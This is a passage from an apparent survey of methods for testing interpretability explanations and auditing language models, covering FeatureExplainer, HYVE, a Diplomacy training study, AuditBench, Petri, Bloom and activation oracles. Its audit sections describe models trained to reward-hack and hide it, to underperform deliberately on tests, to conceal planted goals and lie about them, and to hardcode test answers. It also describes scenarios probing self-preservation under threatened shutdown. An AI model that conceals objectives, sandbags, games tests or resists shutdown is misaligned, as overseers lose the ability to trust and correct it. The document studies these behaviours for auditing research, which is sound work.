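All three descriptions make the same predictions about the French printer message and the English recipe, so a test that compares the strongest activations with unrelated texts cannot distinguish them. A test can distinguish them if it includes the English printer message and the French recipe.

FeatureExplainer's scores for this feature show the same problem. In its detection test, a language model reads the description and tries to pick out the texts that activated the feature from a mixture of active and inactive ones. The original description scored 0.89 out of 1. With the usual five texts of each kind, that means the language model found four of the five active texts and picked none of the inactive ones. It could probably recognise the active texts by their subject alone.

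The test on newly written texts gave a different answer. It uses Cohen's d,

d = (average activation on predicted positives − average activation on controls) / standard deviation,

and the original description scored 0.00. The reported p-value was 1.00, which suggests that the feature was inactive on every text, as it would be if they were all in English. FeatureExplainer then used the failures to write four revisions, all of which mention French.

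| Description, shortened | Detection | d |
|---|---|---|
| Original: knowledge and understanding, about technology and troubleshooting | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Revision 1: French colloquial expressions in informal discussions of technology | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| Revision 2: informal French syntax and phrases, particularly about technology | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| Revision 3: informal French syntax and colloquial phrases about technology | 1.00 | −0.72 |
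| Revision 4: informal French syntax and colloquial expressions about technology | 1.00 | 1.39 |

The first two revisions are much better than the original. The third means almost the same as the second, but its controls activated the feature more than its predicted positives did. Such a large difference in results between near-synonyms must come mostly from the test texts. Most of the p-values reported for this feature and another one fit about six texts per group instead of 12, possibly because some of the 24 were edge cases. One or two unusual texts can easily skew an average over six.

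All four revisions also keep the reference to technology, although the scores do not show that it matters. If the controls were English messages about technology, the explanation "informal French" would have passed too. The feature would have to be tested on informal French about other subjects to show whether it responds to any informal French or only to informal French about technology.

### Counting how often a revision wins

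Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied the same procedure to many features, comparing each original description with up to four revisions. They ranked the descriptions on seven measures and averaged the ranks. A revision ranked first for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the descriptions, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

These percentages compare four revisions with one original, so a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five descriptions were equally good. The results for Gemini and Claude are about that. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first for 37% of features, well above the 20% expected by chance, so that model's revisions were on average worse than its first attempt. Revision clearly helped with the French feature, but the win rates do not show that it usually helps. A better test would compare each final description directly with the original,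 on texts that neither had influenced.

The ranking also gives limited weight to the newly written texts. Only two of the seven measures, Cohen's d and its p-value, use the feature's activity on those texts, and both describe the same difference. The other five mostly assess how well the description fits texts whose activity is already known. For another Gemma feature, "terms related to medical research and methodologies" ranked second even though its predicted positives did not activate the feature significantly more than its controls (p = 0.064). "Coding snippets and equations" ranked first, with a d of 13.07. None of the four revisions ranked above either of these starting descriptions. FeatureExplainer flagged the feature as having more than one meaning and reported the rival descriptions, which was more informative than choosing one.

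FeatureExplainer is suitable for validation queries because a user can start it with her own description. She should look at the scores for her original wording, because the software then revises it, and a successful revision doesn't mean her hypothesis was right.

Her query is also about one feature, so a yes does not show that the feature affects what the model writes. FeatureExplainer can test for such an effect by steering. In one demonstration, the researchers strengthened a feature they had interpreted as Spanish or Hispanic language and culture. The model's continuation of "Hello, my name is" changed from Michael, a student in Iowa, to Carlos, who was going to study in Costa Rica. By default, FeatureExplainer does not use these tests in its ranking.

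A user who doesn't know which feature to examine can start with a companion program, FeatureFinder. It takes groups of texts, sorted by language for example, and searches for features that are more active in one group than in the others. It corrects for multiple comparisons by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the features it reports. Even so, 3,394 features passed for Arabic and Hebrew, and a language model kept only six as specific and relevant. With hundreds of texts per language, a feature can show a statistically significant difference between groups without being specific to one.

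FeatureFinder also did fairly well in a comparison with human experts. Other researchers had spent about a day working out how a small network closes quotation marks, and had identified four important neurons. FeatureFinder found two of them. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so that neuron did not distinguish the groups of texts that the program was comparing. SECA has the same limitation when a concept is common to both classes.

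### Interfering with part of a circuit

HYVE starts with a circuit that other software has located. The components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. For each component, a language model writes code to record its activity and proposes a role. The language model then plans an intervention, writes down the expected result, runs the code, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. Under HYVE's instructions, an ambiguous result counts as a refutation. A refuted hypothesis goes back to the language model, which can propose up to three per component.

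Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 circuits with 163 components, in small networks trained to carry out known programs. One network outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. HYVE found that an MLP layer's activity was very different at "x" than at other letters, and proposed that the layer detects "x". It then replaced the layer's output at an "x" with its output at another letter, and did the reverse. The network's answer changed by 97% to 99% of the predicted amount.

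The table shows HYVE's results with four language models. The description score runs from 0 to 1. Two language-model judges rate each description, and Khan and colleagues use the lower rating.

| Language model | Correct role category | Description score | Correct task | Correct task without the testing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 65% |
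| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 24% |

The category scores look better than they are. There are five role categories, but each applies only to attention heads or only to MLP layers, so always choosing the most common category for each type of component would be right 64% of the time. The description scores are lower but more informative. The testing step, the most laborious part of the procedure, raised them by only 0.01 to 0.07.

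Identifying the task is easier than explaining the components, because HYVE also receives examples of the network's inputs and outputs. Its instructions give these examples priority if they conflict with the explanation, so HYVE can describe a task correctly without understanding the circuit. In a comparison on 31 circuits, the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code identified the tasks as well as HYVE did, although it performed a causal intervention on only 15 of the circuits.

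Many of HYVE's tests failed for practical reasons. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's test designs the soundest, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose designs were weaker. If none of a component's three hypotheses gets support, HYVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, so readers need to know which descriptions passed a test and which were kept without support.

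A test that runs properly may check only part of a hypothesis. In the network that counts "x", an attention head averages the "x" signal equally over the positions so far. HYVE correctly described the head as computing the running fraction of "x", but wrongly added that it gives more weight to positions with an "x". Its planned test was to replace the head's output with an average value and measure the damage. That would disrupt the network's answer whether or not the head weights those positions more heavily, so the test could not reveal the mistake.

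HYVE can also revise a hypothesis after a test refutes it. Khan and colleagues used it on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. One attention head attended mostly to the third number, and HYVE hypothesised that it was the main route for that number. Removing the head did not reduce accuracy, which refuted the hypothesis. HYVE then proposed that the head was a backup, and tested this by removing it together with two other heads that carry the third number. Accuracy fell significantly more than when only the other two were removed. As in the system with two identical parts, removing the head alone had shown only that it was unnecessary while the others worked.

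With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HYVE described eight of this circuit's ten components correctly and the other two partly correctly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest description score on the small networks, HYVE got only one completely right. It often treated a signal's correlation with the answer as evidence that a component helped produce the answer. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the language models, but the result shows that a model that does well on small networks may not do well on a circuit like this one.

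### Telling early games from late ones

The Diplomacy study examines how a model's behaviour changed over 25 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model played games and received rewards, mainly for gaining territory. It generates hypotheses in two ways. In the first, an SAE trained on a different language model processes the game transcripts, and software looks for features whose activity rises or falls with training. A language model then describes these features and groups related ones. In the second, a language model summarises each game, summarises each batch of those summaries, and then lists the trends it finds.

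To test a hypothesis, the researchers give language-model judges two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and ask which came later. The judges answer once without the hypothesis and once with it. The hypothesis passes if it makes them significantly more accurate.

| Source of hypotheses | Passed the test | Experts' helpfulness rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped SAE features | 26 of 29 | 0.85 |
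| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 | 0.63 |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 | 0.90 |

Three experts on the game environment had rated the hypotheses from summaries as the most helpful, but these passed the test least often, so plausibility was a poor guide to the result. The test puts these hypotheses at a disadvantage because each passage is only 250 tokens long. A model that offers peace while planning an attack may reveal this only over several rounds, so failing the test does not show that such a trend is false.

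Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems because of how the researchers choose the passages. Suppose the hypothesis is that references to Napoleon increase with training. The researchers then take the late passage from places where the Napoleon feature is active and choose the early passage at random. A judge who knows the hypothesis will pick the passage that mentions Napoleon and be right, even if such references were equally common throughout training. If the hypothesis had wrongly claimed a decrease, the early passage would have mentioned Napoleon, and the judge would again have been right. The test can refute a description that does not match the feature, but not a claim about whether the behaviour became more common.

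The study also tried choosing both passages at random, which does test the trend. SAE hypotheses then improved accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 8 in the main version. This supports the hypotheses as a group, but the pass rates in the table come from the main version, which is easier. The passages also come from the same training run as the hypotheses. Testing the hypotheses on another run would show whether the trends are typical of this kind of training.

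The hypotheses helped people less than they helped the language-model judges. In a study with 32 volunteers, seven of the 12 hypotheses from SAEs and one of the six from summaries made people more accurate. People who were told that the model increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence identified the later passage every time. The hypothesis that the model increasingly switched to foreign languages raised the language-model judges' accuracy by 34 points but lowered people's by 28, partly because several of the passages contained no foreign language. Each hypothesis received only about eight answers, so the individual figures are rough.

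In a separate experiment, the researchers added ten of the behaviours to an untrained model's instructions. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, which they report as significant (p = 0.006). That p-value fits 20 games per condition, but the paper describes ten, which would give a p-value of about 0.06. The experiment tests causally whether the ten instructions together help a model win, but not whether training produced any of the behaviours.

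The most convincing discovery was that the model repeated its own text, which the researchers could count directly. The model received a small reward for each message it sent in certain phases of the game, and an SAE feature showed that it had begun to send duplicates. While investigating this, the researchers noticed that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, for which it received no reward. A text search confirmed both patterns without relying on the SAE or a language model's judgement.

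### Passing after several attempts

A system that revises a hypothesis until it passes is searching, even if each test could have refuted the hypothesis. With three independent attempts at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%. HYVE's false-alarm rate is unknown because a language model decides whether each result counts as support. Its overall scores also combine descriptions that passed with those that never did. The share of supported descriptions that match the known program would more directly measure whether its tests can be trusted.

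FeatureExplainer writes new texts for each revision, which prevents a description from just fitting the earlier texts. But choosing the best of five scores still favours lucky results. With 12 texts in each group, d has a standard error of about 0.4, so the highest d among five useless descriptions would average almost 0.5, which the paper calls a medium effect. The French revisions with scores above 2 are well above this, but a best score of 0.6 might be due to chance.

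The remedy is to test the chosen description once on held-out texts. This would add little cost, since FeatureExplainer's whole procedure costs about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini. Having a different language model write the final test would also help. If a model's description of a feature fails to distinguish French from technology, the controls it writes may fail to distinguish them too.

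Even a properly held-out test can miss much of what a component does. SIEVE's activation rate measures something like precision but not recall, so it cannot show how much of a neuron's activity a concept accounts for. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 1,000 photographs, of which 200 show curly coats and 800 show woven baskets. The concept "curly dense coat" could have an activation rate of 0.98 and still miss 80% of those photographs.

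SIEVE's grouping step reduces this risk by allowing several descriptions per neuron, but it uses only the 20 photographs that activate the neuron most strongly, which might all show coats. To measure recall, a researcher would need to sample from all the photographs that activate the neuron and check how many fit the description.

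## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

HYVE needs a circuit to explain and FeatureExplainer needs a feature, but someone auditing a whole language model may have only the model and a general worry about it. Researchers stage blind audits to test whether auditors can succeed with only that to start from. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what the behaviour is try to identify it. The study that planted signals in image classifiers also had a known answer, but its participants only had to rate a classifier, not name its fault.

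In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of a model they had trained to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams detected the objective. This shows that such an audit can work, but four teams are too few to estimate how often it would. Taylor and colleagues ran another audit with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Investigators could not identify those models with black-box access alone, which let them send text to a model and read its replies.

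Human audits are hard to repeat because people who have learned what behaviour was planted cannot investigate the same model again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a software agent as the investigator, which let them run thousands of audits and compare tools.

### Fifty-six models to audit

AuditBench contains 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third criticises AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation.

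The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that has the behaviour. The researchers then told each model that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO. Supervised fine-tuning gave the models evasive answers to imitate. KTO also penalised admissions, and made the models harder to audit. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models. Each showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama in test scenarios.

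The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talked to the model under audit, wrote up to 25,000 tokens, and then submitted ten guesses. A language model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

By default, the agent could only chat with the model. Three additional tools gave it other ways to get text from the model. Prefilling makes the model begin its reply with chosen words, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text without the chat format. Each of these tools also had a scaffolded version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs and returned all the results. The agent could also read conversations from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an automated auditor that tries many scenarios.

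Five white-box tools used the model's internal states: SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens, and activation oracles. The logit lens shows which words are already likely at a middle layer, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

| Tool added to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
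| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Unscaffolded versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, but their advantage depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits in the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may reproduce part of one when it continues raw text. Behaviours that arise in ordinary training are usually not described in such documents, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often the tool would uncover them.

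White-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9% on the easiest group, models trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with KTO training, they did about 3.5 percentage points worse than chat alone. In the hardest group, models trained with both conversations and KTO, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

Even the advantage reported for the easiest group may be too high. The researchers adjusted their tools on 12 models, and the published results for this group of 14 include six of them. A fairer estimate would use only the other eight.

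### From a clue to an answer

Chat alone rarely exposed the behaviour of the model that favours Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, an exploratory query had the model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then ran a validation query, comparing how the model treated users from different AI companies, and found the favouritism. In the versions with supervised concealment training, this tool led to the right answer in 15 of 16 audits when the model had learned from documents and 14 of 16 when it had learned from conversations.

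SAEs helped in a similar way with a model that opposes AI regulation. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight of 16 audits, up from one. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. However, this was one of the 12 models on which the researchers had adjusted the tools.

Useful evidence did not always lead to a successful audit, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the agent didn't use its tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

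Tools could also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these audits, it tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it almost never considered otherwise. Petri helped the agent find a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but the agent found concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering the models towards honesty misled the agent more, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

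In other cases, the agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model wrote the expected test answers into its code when it could not solve a programming problem. An SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more enthusiastic. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent interpreted it as flattery.

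These mistakes reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5 as much as those of the tools, and a more capable investigator might make fewer of them. But they show why a tool needs testing in a full audit.

### Ten guesses and no clean models

AuditBench measures misses much better than false alarms. An audit with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a complete success. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so the agent never has to decide whether one exists. The agent would have to submit ten guesses even for an ordinary model.

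Some correct guesses may not depend on evidence. An agent that listed flattery, emotional bonding, self-promotion and deference in every audit would be right about four of the 14 behaviours, or 29%, without talking to the model. Haiku was not doing exactly this, since it identified deference in only 17 of 64 audits with chat alone, but asking it for ten guesses before each audit would show how much of the 35.5% came from the investigation. Having it audit unmodified models would show how many faults it reports when nobody has planted one.

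### Exploring with Petri

Petri starts with seed instructions, written descriptions of situations to try. One seed describes a hospital where an AI system learns that administrators will shut it down if it recommends expensive treatments. A language model acting as auditor creates the situation, plays the other people in it, and supplies simulated files and tools. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A second language model, the judge, then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving users and self-preservation.

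In its first large test, Anthropic applied 111 seeds to 14 models. Five auditors ran every seed, producing 555 conversations per model, and five judges scored each conversation. The published scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over all the seeds, including many that are not designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. A model that got the highest score for self-preservation in 11 scenarios that threatened it with shutdown, and zero in the other 100, would average about 0.10, even though it showed the behaviour every time there was a reason to. Anthropic therefore recommends comparing models rather than interpreting a score by itself.

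Petri can find behaviour that the seed's author did not expect, but it still depends on prior expectations because people choose the scenarios. Anthropic found that language models were poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. The choice of scenarios probably contributed to Petri's weak results in AuditBench, where many of the default seeds concerned high-stakes sabotage. In January 2026, Anthropic announced Petri 2.0, with 70 new scenarios and changes to make its tests more realistic.

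The auditor can also create the behaviour it is looking for. In tests of whistleblowing, it sometimes asked, "Are there any authorities that should know?" A model that then contacted a regulator might just have been following a hint. Naming the behaviour in a seed can make the auditor more reliable, but can also lead it to push the model towards that behaviour.

Anthropic's work on whistleblowing shows how to follow up an exploratory result. Researchers read Petri's conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7, identified four factors that might matter, and varied them in controlled tests on several models. Models were more likely to report wrongdoing when they acted autonomously and when the organisation's leaders were involved. Suspicious remarks, such as one about hiding something from a drug regulator, had a measurable effect only on Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. An auditor who read only the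 Sonnet 3.7 conversations might have expected the effect in every model.

The tests also included scenarios without wrongdoing. In one, a company was discharging clean water into the ocean, which was safe according to the documents. Some of the tested models still tried to report it, though less often. Anthropic warns that Petri's judge can also flag harmless behaviour and miss subtle problems.

### Measuring with Bloom

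*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measuring a behaviour that the user has already named. The tool works in four stages. First, a language model analyses the user's description of the behaviour and any examples. Second, a model generates scenarios that might elicit the behaviour. Third, a model acts out the scenarios with the model under test. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

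The main result is

elicitation rate = conversations that score at least 7 / all conversations.

If 20 of 100 conversations score at least 7, the rate is 20%. Bloom designs its scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so ordinary users would not necessarily see it in a fifth of their conversations. The behaviour may also exist even if the rate is zero. With 100 independent conversations, a behaviour that appears in 3% of such scenarios has about a 5% chance of never appearing.

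Gupta and colleagues ran Bloom on Claude models instructed to show one of ten odd behaviours, and on the same models without those instructions. They hid the instructions from the judge. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

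Bloom also flagged the other behaviours in the ordinary models. For one of these models, it reported concerning levels of emotional bonding in 40% of conversations. The flagged replies may be real faults, harmless replies that the judge misread, or a mix of both. Without the comparison to ordinary models, an auditor could easily take a rate of 40% as evidence that someone had planted the behaviour.

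Bloom's results also depend on which language models run it. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best judge, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations. Models instructed to become more enthusiastic scored about six points higher than ordinary ones when Opus acted out the scenarios, but only one point higher when GPT-5 did. A report of an elicitation rate should therefore include the settings that produced it.

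Bloom answers validation queries about how a model behaves, while Petri is better suited to exploratory ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it. Bloom generates new scenarios, so it can test an idea on held-out data.

### Questions about activations

Petri and Bloom observe what a model writes. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe a way to ask about its internal states in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a copy of the model with further training, which receives activations from the model under study together with a question. The question contains placeholder symbols, and at each one the software changes the oracle's own activation h to

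h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where v is an activation from the model under study. The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h, so the oracle can accept activations of very different sizes.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after the point where an activation came from. It can therefore answer an exploratory query, such as "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", or a validation query, such as whether a statement is true.

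Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models trained to keep secrets. Some gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that secretly followed a coded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The researchers wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that worked better on validation prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the secret cannot choose a question this way.

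In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the best white-box tools, but the agent could not choose what to ask them. It received their answers to one fixed question about activations from 50 standard prompts. AuditBench therefore tested oracles for exploration, but not for checking a suspicion.

### Invented answers and leading questions

An oracle can answer fluently even when it has no information to base its answer on. Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty, and it often guessed wrong. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that 49.4% of the answers to 77 questions were generic. When they asked what a model was uncertain about, a typical reply was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which would fit almost any mathematics problem. A later version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard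 to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that pushing oracles to be specific led them to invent details with confidence.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make their oracle less vague and less prone to making things up. They used better training data, activations from several layers and a stronger injection of those activations. The oracle improved on both problems but still made things up frequently.

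One simple check on the secret-word task was to ask each question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items still had an answer. Out of 100 items, an auditor would get about 18 correct answers instead of 47, but far fewer wrong ones. Agreement is useful evidence because random guesses tend to differ, but the check would miss a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

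Yes-or-no questions can produce that kind of mistake. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on the model Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question, although a leading question might be expected to make an oracle agree. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic (telling the user what they wanted to hear), the oracle was right only 50% of the time. Its probabilities were more informative than its answers, because it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when the model was being sycophantic, with an AUC of 0.83. To use these probabilities, an auditor needs to compare them with the oracle's probabilities for other activations, much as a TCAV score needs a baseline.

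*Telling FIBS* (2026) made such a comparison with eight models that had planted goals. Each model denied having its planted goal, which was a lie, and denied having other goals, which was true. The oracle received the activations but not the text. It separated lies from honest denials with an AUC between 0.80 and 1.00. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, it caught only 6% of one model's lies and between 13% and 99% of the lies from each of the other seven. An auditor who can tolerate only a few false alarms may therefore miss many lies even when the AUC is high.

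The order of the options may also influence an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reverses the two options and averages the results, which offsets a preference for the last option. This method would not help with a question such as "What is the model hiding?", which assumes that the model is hiding something. To measure the effect of that assumption, researchers could ask the same question about ordinary models and count how often the oracle falsely reports a secret.

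Oracles can also sometimes answer correctly by reconstructing the text around an activation, which gives an auditor only information she could have read herself. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) controls for this by making models with different secret words produce the same neutral text. If an oracle can still identify a model's secret word, the information must have come from the activations.

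Newer systems don't take questions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) studies natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. An auditor can't bias the description with a leading question, but it can still contain invented details, and she has to search it for an answer to her query.

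### Planted and learned behaviours

A method that fails to find planted behaviours is unlikely to be reliable for learned ones, but success with planted behaviours is weaker evidence that a method will find learned ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces that are easy to read in its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that these traces may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults emerged gradually from varied training. Karvonen and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data, but they still describe their models as simplified.

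Activation oracles have a further advantage in these experiments because researchers build them from the original model, before anyone has planted a behaviour. If a fault developed during the original training, researchers would have no clean copy to build from. According to *When activation oracles learn not to read*, a blog post on the secret-word experiments, an oracle built from a model that already had a secret word rarely recovered it.

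Planted behaviours may be harder to find in one respect, because AuditBench's models were specifically trained not to disclose them, whereas many ordinary faults appear once someone asks the right question. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences, so AuditBench's 58% is not an estimate of how often the same agent would find a fault in a commercial model.

In AuditBench, a language model scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours other than the planted ones and found that some models continued past the end of their replies and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20% of the transcripts, almost all of them from models with KTO training. The researchers traced it to a mistake in the training data, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected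 model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

The fault was conspicuous, so finding it is weak evidence that a scan would detect a subtle one. The scan also flagged other unplanned behaviours, but the researchers could not reliably reproduce any of them in about 17,000 further responses.
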